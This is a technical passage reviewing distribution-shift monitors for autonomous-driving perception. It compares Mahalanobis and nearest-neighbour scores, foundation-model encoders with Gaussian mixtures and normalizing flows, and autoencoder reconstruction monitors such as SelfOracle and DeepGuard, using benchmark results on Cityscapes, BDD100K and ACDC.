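On images close to the training data, rejecting a few pixels lowers the risk a lot. On the KITTI-360 validation images, rejecting about 6.5% of the pixels lowers the ResNet version's risk from 25.3% to 15%. On BDD100K, no network can meet the risk limit without rejecting nearly every pixel. Even the best network has a risk of 28.6% there when it keeps half the pixels.

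The distance also detects errors less reliably on datasets where the networks make more of them. The AUC for separating correct pixels from incorrect ones was 0.88 to 0.89 on the Cityscapes validation images, but 0.54 to 0.73 on BDD100K. With PSPNet, stricter thresholds raised the risk on several datasets because they removed correct pixels first. Different cameras and labelling rules explain part of the decline. Some BDD100K cameras don't face straight ahead, and A2D2 splits some Cityscapes classes into finer ones.

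These results don't show how well a whole-frame alarm would work. A frame monitor could use the share of rejected pixels as its shift score, but that requires one fixed threshold for all frames. Henriksson and colleagues instead tried 60 thresholds between the smallest and largest distance in each image, then averaged the results over the dataset. They acknowledge that a vehicle can't do this while driving, and that their results are the best the measure could achieve. They could identify BDD100K as a whole as out-of-distribution, but report that judging single images remains difficult.

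### Why the distance fails near the training data

A covariance matrix for 2,048 channels contains about 2.1 million distinct numbers, which engineers must estimate from the training frames. With fewer frames than channels, the matrix has no inverse. *Igeood* (2022) notes that this often happens and that the usual substitute is a pseudo-inverse. The pseudo-inverse gives zero weight to any direction in which the training frames never varied, so a shift monitor that uses it gives a score of zero to a frame that is unusual only in such a direction. Adding a small constant to each variance avoids this problem.

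Having more frames than channels isn't enough either. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, drew artificial training and test points from the same Gaussian distribution. With $n$ training points and $d$ dimensions, the training points have an average squared distance of $d$. For a new point from the same distribution, the expected value is

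$$\frac{d\,(n+1)}{n-d-2}$$

For 2,000 dimensions and 5,000 training points, this gives typical distances of about 45 for training points and 58 for new ones. With 20,000 training points, the typical distance for new points falls to 47. A threshold set on the training frames would therefore flag nearly every new frame, which is a strong reason to use a separate calibration set. Maciejewski and colleagues conclude that the monitor can recognize shifted points only beyond a distance of about 62 with 5,000 training points, or 50 with 20,000.

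They also tested a shift of 8 units, which is eight standard deviations of a single channel. The t-statistic for the difference between shifted and ordinary points rose from 39 with 5,000 training points to 154 with 50,000, but it also grows with the number of test points, which increased as well. Correcting for that, and assuming the distances are normally distributed, gives AUROCs of about 0.71 and 0.75, so ten times as much training data improved detection only a little.

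The other cause is the number of dimensions. Even if engineers knew the covariance exactly, the squared distances of ordinary points would average 2,000 with a standard deviation of 63. The shift would add only 64, so a large change in one channel would be hard to distinguish from the random variation across all 2,000.

Real features gave less consistent results. Maciejewski and colleagues compared five scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tested each network on the other CIFAR dataset, which is similar to the training data, and on images of house numbers, which are more distant. The local outlier factor compares how densely training points surround the new point with how densely they surround its neighbours. The table shows AUROC.

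| Score | CIFAR-10 network, similar | CIFAR-10 network, distant | CIFAR-100 network, similar | CIFAR-100 network, distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance | 0.874 | 0.930 | 0.733 | 0.752 |
| Scaled by each channel's variance | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.698 | 0.859 |
| Mahalanobis, shared covariance | 0.782 | 0.911 | 0.657 | 0.818 |
| Mahalanobis, separate covariances | 0.859 | 0.893 | 0.694 | 0.813 |
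| Local outlier factor | 0.872 | 0.930 | 0.734 | 0.835 |

The original method's shared covariance did worst on both similar shifts, while ordinary distance, which needs no covariance, did well. Before relying on the Mahalanobis distance, an engineer should therefore check that it beats ordinary distance on their network.

### Relative distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found the same drowning effect in a real network. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, only the 120 directions with the largest variance separated the two datasets. The rest added similar amounts to both. Their remedy is to subtract the distance $d_0^2$ to a single Gaussian fitted to the whole training set, ignoring classes:

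$$s(x) = \min_c\, \left[\, d_c^2(x) - d_0^2(x) \,\right]$$

In the relative Mahalanobis distance, directions that don't distinguish the classes contribute about equally to both terms, so their contributions largely cancel. Using it instead of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance raised AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811. The gain was smaller or absent for most large pre-trained networks fine-tuned on the task, one of which scored 0.944 with the ordinary distance and 0.931 with the relative one.

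This fix is hard to apply to whole frames. If the monitor uses one Gaussian for all frames, the two distances are identical and the score is always zero. Engineers could group the frames into scene types, such as city and motorway. But if fog moves a frame in a direction that doesn't distinguish those types, the subtraction removes the change that the monitor should detect.

### Feature normalization

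In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) trace many detection failures to the length of the feature vector. In many networks, length varies far more than a Gaussian model predicts, and images with short vectors get low shift scores whether or not they are familiar. Black or single-colour images often escape detection because their activations are weak, so a detector could miss a covered camera lens.

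Their repair divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, covariance and distances. For example, (4, 3) and (8, 6) both become (0.8, 0.6). With 95% of ordinary images accepted, the average share of shifted images missed across 44 image classifiers fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. In a separate test with 17 kinds of simple artificial image, three networks failed on 5, 10 and 14 kinds without this normalization and on none with it.

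Normalization made results worse for three of the 44 networks, including a standard ResNet-50, where misses rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. This exception matters because ResNet-50 is a common backbone for driving detectors. With normalization, the distance measure also misses fog that weakens all channels equally, as the scaled boxes do. The artificial images were detectable because their features also pointed in unusual directions.

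### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour score requires no Gaussian assumption or covariance matrix. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) describes the basic method, which stores the normalized feature vectors of the training images and scores a new image by the distance from its normalized feature vector to the $k$-th nearest stored vector.

This suits driving data that falls into separate groups, like the city and motorway frames in the earlier box example, which centre on (7, 2) and (2, 7). With equally many frames of each, a single Gaussian fitted to all of them has its mean at (4.5, 4.5). A frame there gets a Mahalanobis distance of zero, even though no training frame looked like it. Its distance to the nearest group's centre is about 3.5.

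The choice of $k$ matters more with video. A small $k$ lets one odd training frame make similar frames look familiar. But even with $k = 50$, all the neighbours may be near copies from a few seconds of one drive, so it makes sense to thin out the stored frames first.

In Müller and Hein's comparison, nearest neighbours missed 48.9% of shifted images on average and did not beat the repaired Mahalanobis distance. On the driving frames of Schmidt and colleagues, nearest neighbours performed almost exactly like the mixture of Gaussians. That test didn't include a Mahalanobis distance to a single mean, so it doesn't show whether that distance or nearest neighbours works better on street scenes.

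Computation is rarely a reason to choose between Mahalanobis distance and comparison with stored vectors. For 2,048 channels, a Mahalanobis distance takes about 4 million multiplications per frame. Comparing the frame with 20,000 stored vectors takes about 41 million, plus 164 megabytes of memory. Running ResNet-50 on a full Cityscapes frame takes roughly 170 billion. Computation becomes a serious concern only when a monitor searches separately for every position, as *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) does with a segmentation network's features. With 2,048 positions and a library of 100,000 vectors, that would take about 420 billion multiplications, more than running the backbone.

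### Object detectors and lidar scans

There is less evidence for whole-frame distances in object detectors. In *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis written with Volvo, Chen and Wang (2025) measured the ordinary distance between a frame's features in YOLOv5's backbone and the centre of the training data. In the CARLA driving simulator, frames from the training town mostly had distances of 180 to 200, frames from other towns 220 to 260, and unrelated images 260 to 280. Adding noise increased the distance and lowered detection accuracy. But Chen and Wang didn't test real camera images, and added noise is a much simpler change than rain or a new city.

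Most recent detector methods score individual objects. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) measures a Mahalanobis distance on ResNet-50 features averaged inside each box. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) use normalizing flows, a type of learned density model, to estimate how common each object's internal 256-number description was among correct detections in training. They use this estimate to correct the confidence and box uncertainty of a camera detector and a lidar detector on nuScenes. When they brightened the camera images, the densities shifted steadily away from their usual values, so averaging the densities over all objects in a frame might work as a frame score.

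Lidar research has the same focus. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2022) applies the Mahalanobis distance to one feature vector per detected object. It avoids the full feature grid because the grid would mix in other objects and the surroundings, which is information a whole-scan monitor would need. Two later methods work at a finer scale. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) models the features of each pixel in an image made from the scan. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) gives each point an anomaly score.

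The nearest-neighbour baseline in TRIM is the closest to a whole-scan distance, because it compares summary statistics of an entire scan with those of training scans. Yatbaz and colleagues tested how well it predicts missed road users, so their results are only weak evidence about whether it would detect heavy rain or a replacement sensor.

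## Scoring frames with a separate foundation model

A monitor can also take its feature vectors from a large pretrained image encoder that runs alongside the driving network on the same frames. Hodge and colleagues describe a version that needs no training for the driving task. It measures Mahalanobis distances in the features of models such as CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. The most detailed test on street scenes is the benchmark by Keser and colleagues, which covers 19 encoders and five scores.

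### Building the monitor

The pipeline has three steps:

1. Run every image from the driving network's training set through the encoder, whose weights stay fixed, and keep one feature vector per image.
2. Fit a model of how these vectors are distributed.
3. Run each new frame through the same encoder and score it by how poorly its vector fits the model.

The monitor works with closed perception software, but it needs the training images, which a supplier may also keep secret. In that case, the supplier could run the encoder itself and hand over only the fitted model.

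The 19 encoders belong to four families. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images. DINO learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without using its labels. DINOv2, its successor, learned from 142 million images. Grounding DINO detects objects described in text. The monitor uses only its image encoder, a Swin Transformer, which processes an image at several scales. Keser and colleagues join the features of this encoder's last three layers, which may help with weather, since earlier layers often respond to it more strongly.

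The simplest score, mean-feature similarity, is the cosine between a frame's vector and the average training vector, as in the worked example with two channels. A variant averages the cosines between the frame's vector and every training vector. Keser and colleagues consider this variant too slow for a vehicle, but scaling the training vectors to length 1 and averaging them in advance gives the same result with one comparison per frame.

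A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around most of the training vectors. The parameter ν limits the share of training vectors that may fall outside the boundary, and the score depends on how far inside or outside it a new vector lies. The other two scores estimate a probability density, which is higher where training vectors are more common.

#### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture describes the training vectors as several overlapping clusters:

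$$p(f) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(f \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k), \qquad s(f) = -\log p(f)$$

Cluster $k$ has mean $\mu_k$, covariance $\Sigma_k$ and weight $\pi_k$, and the weights sum to 1. With one cluster, the score is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant.

Several clusters help with the earlier city and motorway frames, which are centred on (7, 2) and (2, 7), because they give the empty space between the two groups a low density. In a mixture of two equal clusters with variance 1, the density at the midpoint is about 260 times lower than at either centre.

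Keser and colleagues choose the number of clusters with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters. The penalty matters because modeling one cluster of 1,024-number vectors takes about 526,000 parameters, and Cityscapes has only 2,975 training images.

#### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow doesn't assume that the vectors form Gaussian clusters. It is a neural network $g$ that learns to reshape the training vectors into a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. Each step is reversible, so the density of the original vector follows from the density of the reshaped one:

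$$\log p(f) = \log \mathcal{N}(g(f) \mid 0, I) + \log\left|\det J_g(f)\right|$$

Here $J_g(f)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs of $g$ with respect to its inputs. Its determinant measures how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around $f$. As with the mixture, the shift score is the negative log density.

Computing such a determinant is normally slow for long vectors. Keser and colleagues use a design called Real-NVP, which splits the vector into two halves, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and changes only the second:

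$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = x_2 \odot \exp(s(x_1)) + t(x_1)$$

Two small networks, $s$ and $t$, take the first half of the vector and compute how to scale and shift the second half, and $\odot$ denotes elementwise multiplication. The log determinant is then the sum of the outputs of $s$. Further layers reorder the entries so that every part of the vector changes.

For example, suppose a vector has two numbers, and when the first is 1, the layer has learned to halve the second and subtract 1. The vector (1, 2) becomes (1, 0), near the centre of the Gaussian, and its shift score is 3.0. The vector (1, 8) becomes (1, 3) and scores 7.5.

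Normalizing flows are poor at detecting out-of-distribution images when fitted to raw pixels. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, 2020) found that a flow trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. The flow had learned how neighbouring pixels relate, which is similar in many kinds of image. Fitting the flow to a network's features instead avoids much of this problem. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (*Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, 2024) fitted a flow to a pretrained classifier's features in one pass through the training data, and it separated ImageNet photographs from pictures of textures with an AUROC of 0.982.

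### Benchmark results

Ordinary frames are the positive class in this benchmark, so FPR95 is the share of shifted frames that the monitor misses.

For most tests, they fitted the scores to the Cityscapes training images and used the Cityscapes validation images as ordinary frames. For the ACDC tests, they used ACDC's own clear-weather images for both purposes, so a change of dataset can't explain the results. The table shows FPR95 with a normalizing flow for one encoder from each family.

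| Shifted frames | Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | CLIP (RN50x64) | DINO (ViT-B/8) | DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Cityscapes, inserted objects | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Cityscapes, light synthetic fog | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Cityscapes, heavy synthetic fog | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Cityscapes, synthetic lens flare | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
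| Cityscapes, synthetic rain | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| ACDC fog | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| ACDC night | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| ACDC rain | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ACDC snow | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Indian Driving Dataset | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Grounding DINO does best overall, but only with the right density model. On Lost and Found, its FPR95 is 0.52 with mean-feature similarity, 0.54 with a one-class support vector machine, 0.32 with a Gaussian mixture and 0.16 with a flow. With CLIP's RN50x64, the first three methods range from 0.23 to 0.27, and the flow does worst, at 0.37. An engineer therefore has to choose the encoder and the density model together.

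The top results are probably somewhat optimistic. The 19 encoders and five scores give 95 combinations, and Keser and colleagues identified the best ones on the same images they used to report results. ACDC also has only about 100 validation images for each condition, so the difference between 0.35 and 0.22 on rain could be partly due to chance.

#### Synthetic and real weather

Grounding DINO misses none of the synthetic rain images but about a third of the real ones from ACDC. The synthetic images have raindrops on the camera lens, while ACDC's mostly show wet roads after the rain has stopped, so a test with synthetic raindrops can't establish whether a monitor will detect a wet road. Real weather isn't always harder to detect than synthetic weather, since Grounding DINO has little trouble with real fog and snow.

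Keser and colleagues suggest that the encoders respond more strongly to disturbances at the sensor than to changes in the scene, but their CLIP results don't fit this well. CLIP misses 47% of the images with lens flare, a sensor effect, but only 3% of the snow images. CLIP also gives the best result on ACDC rain, an FPR95 of 0.14 with a one-class support vector machine, so no single encoder is best for every kind of weather.

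DINOv2 is a poor choice for most weather shifts, and larger versions don't help. With a flow, its smallest version misses 15% of the ACDC snow images and 24% of the fog images, while the largest misses 28% and 46%.

### ImageNet encoders and the segmentation network's own signals

Keser and colleagues also tested encoders of similar design trained only to classify ImageNet photographs, and took several scores from DeepLabV3+, a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. The table below shows FPR95 from the paper's full results, which differ from its summary in two numbers.

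| Source and score | Lost and Found | Inserted objects | Heavy fog | Synthetic rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B, flow | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet, Swin-B, flow | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50, flow | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, flow | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Segmentation network, GradNorm | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Segmentation network, nearest neighbours | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
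| Segmentation network, output entropy | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

CLIP's broader training helps a ResNet-50 detect unfamiliar objects but makes almost no difference for fog and rain. A small ImageNet encoder may therefore be enough for a monitor that only has to detect weather.

GradNorm nearly matches the best foundation model on fog and rain without using a second network. It measures the size of the gradients produced by comparing the segmentation network's output with a uniform distribution over the classes. It fails on inserted objects, perhaps because they change too little of the image.

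The nearest-neighbour baseline's AUROC looks suspiciously low at 0.57 on heavy fog and 0.42 on synthetic rain, because Schmidt and colleagues got more than 0.98 on both from another Cityscapes network. A driving network's own features can evidently work much better than this baseline suggests, so the benchmark probably exaggerates the advantage of a separate encoder.

A separate encoder may have an advantage in light fog. Grounding DINO reaches an AUROC of 0.86 on the lightest fog, compared with 0.678 for the Cityscapes network's features. This comparison assumes that the lightest fog has the same density in both studies, which seems likely. But light fog barely affects segmentation, so many of the extra alarms would be unnecessary.

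### Filtering frames from Indian roads

Keser and colleagues tested whether high shift scores also indicate perception errors. They ran three Cityscapes-trained versions of DeepLabV3+, each with a different backbone, on the Indian Driving Dataset. They used Grounding DINO and a flow to rank the Indian frames by familiarity, then measured mean intersection over union on the most familiar ones.

| Frames kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
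|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.58% | 45.85% | 34.22% |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.73% | 46.81% | 35.40% |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.86% | 48.35% | 36.59% |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.38% | 50.52% | 38.36% |

Keeping a random quarter of the frames would leave the results about the same, so the score clearly carries some information about errors. Accuracy rises at every step for all three backbones, even though the monitor uses nothing from the segmentation networks.

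For a vehicle, the gain of 5.8 percentage points with ResNet-50 doesn't justify discarding three quarters of the frames. The network still performs badly on the frames that remain. If mean intersection over union behaved like a simple average over frames, the discarded frames would score about 41.6%, only 8 points below those the filter keeps. The test also assumes, as Keser and colleagues acknowledge, that something else handles every discarded frame perfectly, but no driver or backup system could do that for 75% of a journey.

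A real monitor wouldn't keep a quarter of these frames. In the benchmark, the same encoder and flow had an FPR95 of 0.00 on the Indian Driving Dataset, so a threshold that lets 95% of Cityscapes frames pass would reject practically every Indian frame. Rejecting them is reasonable when the network scores 43.58% on that dataset, but the filtering test therefore measures how well the monitor ranks frames when it would reject nearly all of them. The ranking could still help developers decide which Indian frames to label first.

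### Harmless changes that affect the encoder

An encoder can respond to properties of an image that have nothing to do with the road. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the invisible traces that JPEG compression, resizing and camera settings leave in images. Photographs of a given subject often come from similar equipment, so an encoder can use these traces to guess the subject. For example, football pictures tend to be taken with longer focal lengths than pictures of building plots.

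To test this explanation, they assigned each ImageNet class its own JPEG setting and varied how often images used their class's setting. The more often they did, the more information about JPEG compression the trained network's features contained. The features also contained more information about resizing and camera make, which the researchers hadn't linked to the classes.

A monitor built on such an encoder might raise alarms after a supplier changes the camera or the video compression, even if the driving network works as well as before. Engineers can check for this by recompressing ordinary calibration frames and measuring how much their shift scores rise.

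The same traces cast doubt on the benchmark's result for inserted objects. A generative model added those objects to Cityscapes images, and Stojnić and colleagues found that networks more sensitive to hidden traces were also better at recognizing generated images. Grounding DINO's FPR95 of 0.02 may therefore partly reflect the editing. Inserting ordinary cars with the same tool would show how much the editing contributes.

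DINOv2 is among the encoders least sensitive to these traces. Its training randomly changes colours, blurs images and turns some grey, which teaches it to ignore such differences. This might also explain why it often misses fog and lens flare, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the original DINO was trained with similar changes and detected heavy synthetic fog much better.

### Harmful changes that the encoder misses

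If the separate encoder is more robust than the driving network, its features may hardly change in conditions that make the driving network fail. The detector could then miss the failure, which is more dangerous than a false alarm.

In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that this could happen. They used an image generator to change the appearance of real driving scenes, adding effects such as heavy snow, dusk or motion blur, while keeping the road layout and the correct path almost unchanged. They then tested three planners with both their original image backbones and a frozen DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The table shows how much each planner's driving score, which combines safety, progress and comfort, fell on styles absent from training.

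| Planner | Original backbone | Frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| LTF | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | 7.9% | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | 5.8% | 0.7% |

In Wang and colleagues' visualizations of individual scenes, DINOv3's features stayed nearly the same across styles, while those of GTRS-Dense's own backbone changed a lot. A DINOv3 monitor beside the original GTRS-Dense might therefore miss snow that makes the planner drive worse. Wang and colleagues didn't test a monitor, and a flow might detect small changes that their visualizations hide. Still, an encoder whose robustness suits it to driving could be a bad monitor for a less robust network.

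Using the same foundation model in the monitor and the planner also doesn't guarantee that both respond to the same changes. When Wang and colleagues trained a smaller DINOv3 together with the LTF planner, the planner's score fell by 7.5% on the new styles, compared with 2.2% when DINOv3 stayed frozen. A monitor that runs the original DINOv3 may therefore miss changes that affect the retrained copy.

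### Computing load

Keser and colleagues measured the encoders' speed on full-size Cityscapes frames with an Nvidia A40, a graphics card for data centres. CLIP's ResNet-50 processed 64 frames per second, its RN50x64 processed 31, and Grounding DINO's Swin-B processed 16. With Swin-B on that card, a car with six cameras, like the cars that recorded nuScenes, could score fewer than three frames per second from each camera.

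That may be enough for shifts such as fog or a new country, which last much longer than a second. Keser and colleagues suggest scoring only one frame out of every few or shrinking the images. Skipping frames delays the alarm when a lens suddenly becomes dirty, and smaller images may hide distant objects.

The monitor adds almost no load if the driving network already uses a frozen foundation model, as Wang's planners do. It can then read the features that the planner receives and compute only their density. It would also no longer miss a shift merely because a second encoder is more robust than the driving network. However, engineers would need access to those features, which closed perception software may not provide.

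## Using reconstruction error as a sign of novelty

A second network, trained to compress and reconstruct ordinary driving frames, can also produce a shift score. The monitor scores each new frame by how much the reconstruction differs from the original. Like a monitor with a separate encoder, this monitor can run alongside closed perception software.

### Autoencoders and their errors

The copying network is an autoencoder. Its encoder turns a frame $x$ into a code $z$ with far fewer numbers than the frame has pixel values, and its decoder turns the code back into an image $x'$. Training adjusts both parts to bring $x'$ as close to $x$ as possible. The code is too small to hold every pixel, so the network has to rely on regularities in the training frames, such as road at the bottom and sky at the top. It should therefore reconstruct a frame poorly if the frame lacks these regularities.

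The usual measure of the difference is the mean squared error over all pixels and colours:

$$d(x,x') = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}\left(x_{ijc}-x'_{ijc}\right)^2$$

Here $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the image and $C$ is the number of colour channels, usually three.

Suppose each image has only two pixels, and in training both always had the same brightness. An autoencoder can encode an image as the average of its two pixels and output that number for both. It rebuilds (4, 4) exactly but turns (8, 0) into (4, 4), with a mean squared error of (4² + 4²)/2 = 16.

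Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same error in decibels. For pixel values from 0 to 255, it is

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{d(x,x')}$$

A copy that is off by 10 brightness levels at every pixel has a PSNR of about 28 dB, and one that is off by 20 has about 22 dB. A low PSNR means a large reconstruction error, which indicates an unfamiliar frame.

A variational autoencoder gives each frame a range of possible codes. Its encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every number in the code, which define a distribution $q(z|x)$, and the decoder works from a random draw. Training minimizes

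$$J(x,q) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\right)$$

The first term is small if the decoder gives the original image a high probability. The second grows as the codes move away from a standard Gaussian, so it keeps the codes of ordinary frames together in one region. Many monitors still use plain squared error as the score. Some conformal detectors, which combine evidence from several frames, also build on variational autoencoders.

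### SelfOracle

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) describe SelfOracle, a reconstruction monitor for networks that steer a car directly from camera images. They tested it with three such networks (Nvidia's DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur), all of which learn by imitating a human driver.

The tests took place in the Udacity driving simulator on three tracks. The team recorded 124,638 training images over ten laps of each track in normal conditions. Each network then drove two laps of every track in eight conditions: normal, a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-night cycle combined with each kind of weather. The intensity of the light and weather rose and fell in 60-second cycles. The simulator recorded a misbehaviour whenever the car hit something or left the road, then put the car back on the track.

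SelfOracle has five versions. Four reconstruct single images with an autoencoder, which is either simple (one hidden layer), deep (five fully connected layers), convolutional or variational. The fifth uses an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to predict the current frame from the frames before it. All five average the most recent errors, so a single odd frame is less likely to set off an alarm.

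#### Fitting the threshold

Stocco and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to the errors on the training images. Its cumulative distribution $F$ gives the threshold for any false alarm rate $\varepsilon$ that the designers choose:

$$\theta = F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$$

They chose a gamma distribution because the score is a sum of squared pixel errors, which roughly follows a gamma distribution if the pixel errors are roughly normal. For the variational autoencoder on DAVE-2's images, the fitted shape was 15 and the rate 392, so the average score was 0.038. The threshold is about 0.056 for a 5% false alarm rate and 0.065 for 1%.

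Fitting the curve to training images is reasonable here because the car later drives the same tracks. On new streets, even ordinary frames would tend to have larger errors, so more of them would exceed the threshold.

#### Detection and false alarms

The team cut the recordings into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. An alarm counted as correct only if it came in a window that ended 50 frames (more than four seconds) before a misbehaviour. An alarm in most other windows counted as false, even in heavy rain. The table combines the results for the three driving networks at a chosen false alarm rate of 5%.

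| Monitor | AUROC | Misbehaviours predicted | False alarms, changed conditions | False alarms, normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.907 | 72.4% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.911 | 55.9% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 3.6% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| LSTM | 0.915 | 9.8% | 0.7% | 0% |
| DeepRoad | 0.799 | 32.7% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

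The 77% and the 1% false alarm rate given together in the paper's introduction come from different thresholds. At the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, the variational autoencoder predicted 55.9% of the misbehaviours and had false alarm rates of 5.2% in changed conditions and 0.2% in normal ones.

For the first three autoencoders, the false alarm rate in normal conditions is close to the chosen 5%. This supports the gamma fit, but the comparison is loose because the chosen rate applies to single reconstruction errors and the measured rate to three-second windows. The fit clearly failed for the LSTM, whose threshold was so high that it missed 90% of the misbehaviours, even though its AUROC is almost as high as the variational autoencoder's.

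The convolutional autoencoder raised false alarms more often in normal conditions than in changed ones. Perhaps it reconstructs dark or hazy images more easily than clear ones. If so, its reconstruction error would be a poor sign of novelty.

#### Warning time

Stocco and colleagues also varied the gap between the alarm and the misbehaviour. Performance declined only slowly as the gap grew to about 60 frames, which is the basis for the claim that SelfOracle can warn up to six seconds ahead. They advise caution because the simulator is designed to worsen the weather gradually. An alarm six seconds before a crash may have been triggered by rain that had been falling for some time, rather than by any sign of the crash itself.

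#### Predicting driving errors from novelty

SelfOracle computes a shift score, but it was tested on how well it predicts failures. Only 28% of the variational autoencoder's alarms in changed conditions came before a misbehaviour. Many of the others probably occurred in weather that was new to the driving network but didn't cause it problems.

The differences between the driving networks support this. All three faced the same kinds of weather, but Chauffeur had only 121 windows that preceded a misbehaviour, compared with 196 for DAVE-2 and 209 for Epoch. The share of correct alarms was 20% with Chauffeur and about 33% with the other two. With a better driving network, a larger share of the alarms is therefore unnecessary. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) gives the cause as the main criticism of SelfOracle: the autoencoder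 shares only its training images with the driving network.

#### DeepRoad and DeepGuard

DeepRoad, the rival method in the table, takes features from VGG19, an ImageNet classifier, and compresses them to three numbers. It scores each image by its average distance to the nearest training images. DeepRoad predicted fewer than half as many misbehaviours as the variational autoencoder, with a similar false alarm rate. Stocco and colleagues had to write their own version because DeepRoad's code was not available, and their version was so slow that they gave it only 3,000 training images. Three numbers also preserve very little of what VGG19 extracts, so the result doesn't show that reconstruction is better than feature distances in general.

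*DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) used the same simulator and driving networks, and made the car's reaction depend on the size of the error. An error above 0.05 can lead to a lane-departure warning. Above 0.059 the car also slows down, and above 0.069 it brakes and hands over control. These reactions prevented 87% to 89% of the predicted misbehaviours, but almost any alarm can prevent a crash if it stops the car, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The variational version also raised false alarms in 10% to 15% of the windows without a misbehaviour.

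It predicted 80% to 94% of the misbehaviours, depending on the driving network, compared with 76% to 81% for SelfOracle. But the SelfOracle figures are identical to those in the original paper, so the two monitors were apparently never tested on the same drives.

### PSNR beside a segmentation network

Löhdefink, Fehrling and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception*, tested reconstruction on real street images. They trained an autoencoder and ERFNet, a segmentation network, on the same images, once with Cityscapes and once with BDD100K. The autoencoder compresses a Cityscapes image of 1024 by 512 pixels to 16,384 numbers, 1/96 of the number of pixel values. The table shows the average PSNR in decibels and ERFNet's mean intersection over union (mIoU).

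| Test images | PSNR, Cityscapes-trained | mIoU, Cityscapes-trained | PSNR, BDD100K-trained | mIoU, BDD100K-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 29.55 | 81.2% | 25.18 | 45.5% |
| Cityscapes, validation | 28.24 | 66.7% | 25.13 | 43.9% |
| BDD100K, training | 21.01 | 23.1% | 25.87 | 53.8% |
| BDD100K, validation | 21.26 | 26.7% | 25.37 | 49.0% |
| KITTI | 20.13 | 51.1% | 22.10 | 44.1% |

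The Cityscapes-trained monitor clearly detects the move to BDD100K. PSNR falls from 28.24 dB on Cityscapes validation images to 21.26 dB on BDD100K, so the squared error is about five times as large. Segmentation accuracy falls by 40 percentage points.

In the other direction, with the autoencoder trained on BDD100K, the monitor barely detects the shift to Cityscapes. PSNR is 25.37 dB on the BDD100K validation images and 25.13 dB on the Cityscapes ones, although the country and the camera are different. BDD100K varies so much in weather and light that the autoencoder may have learned to reconstruct almost any street scene.

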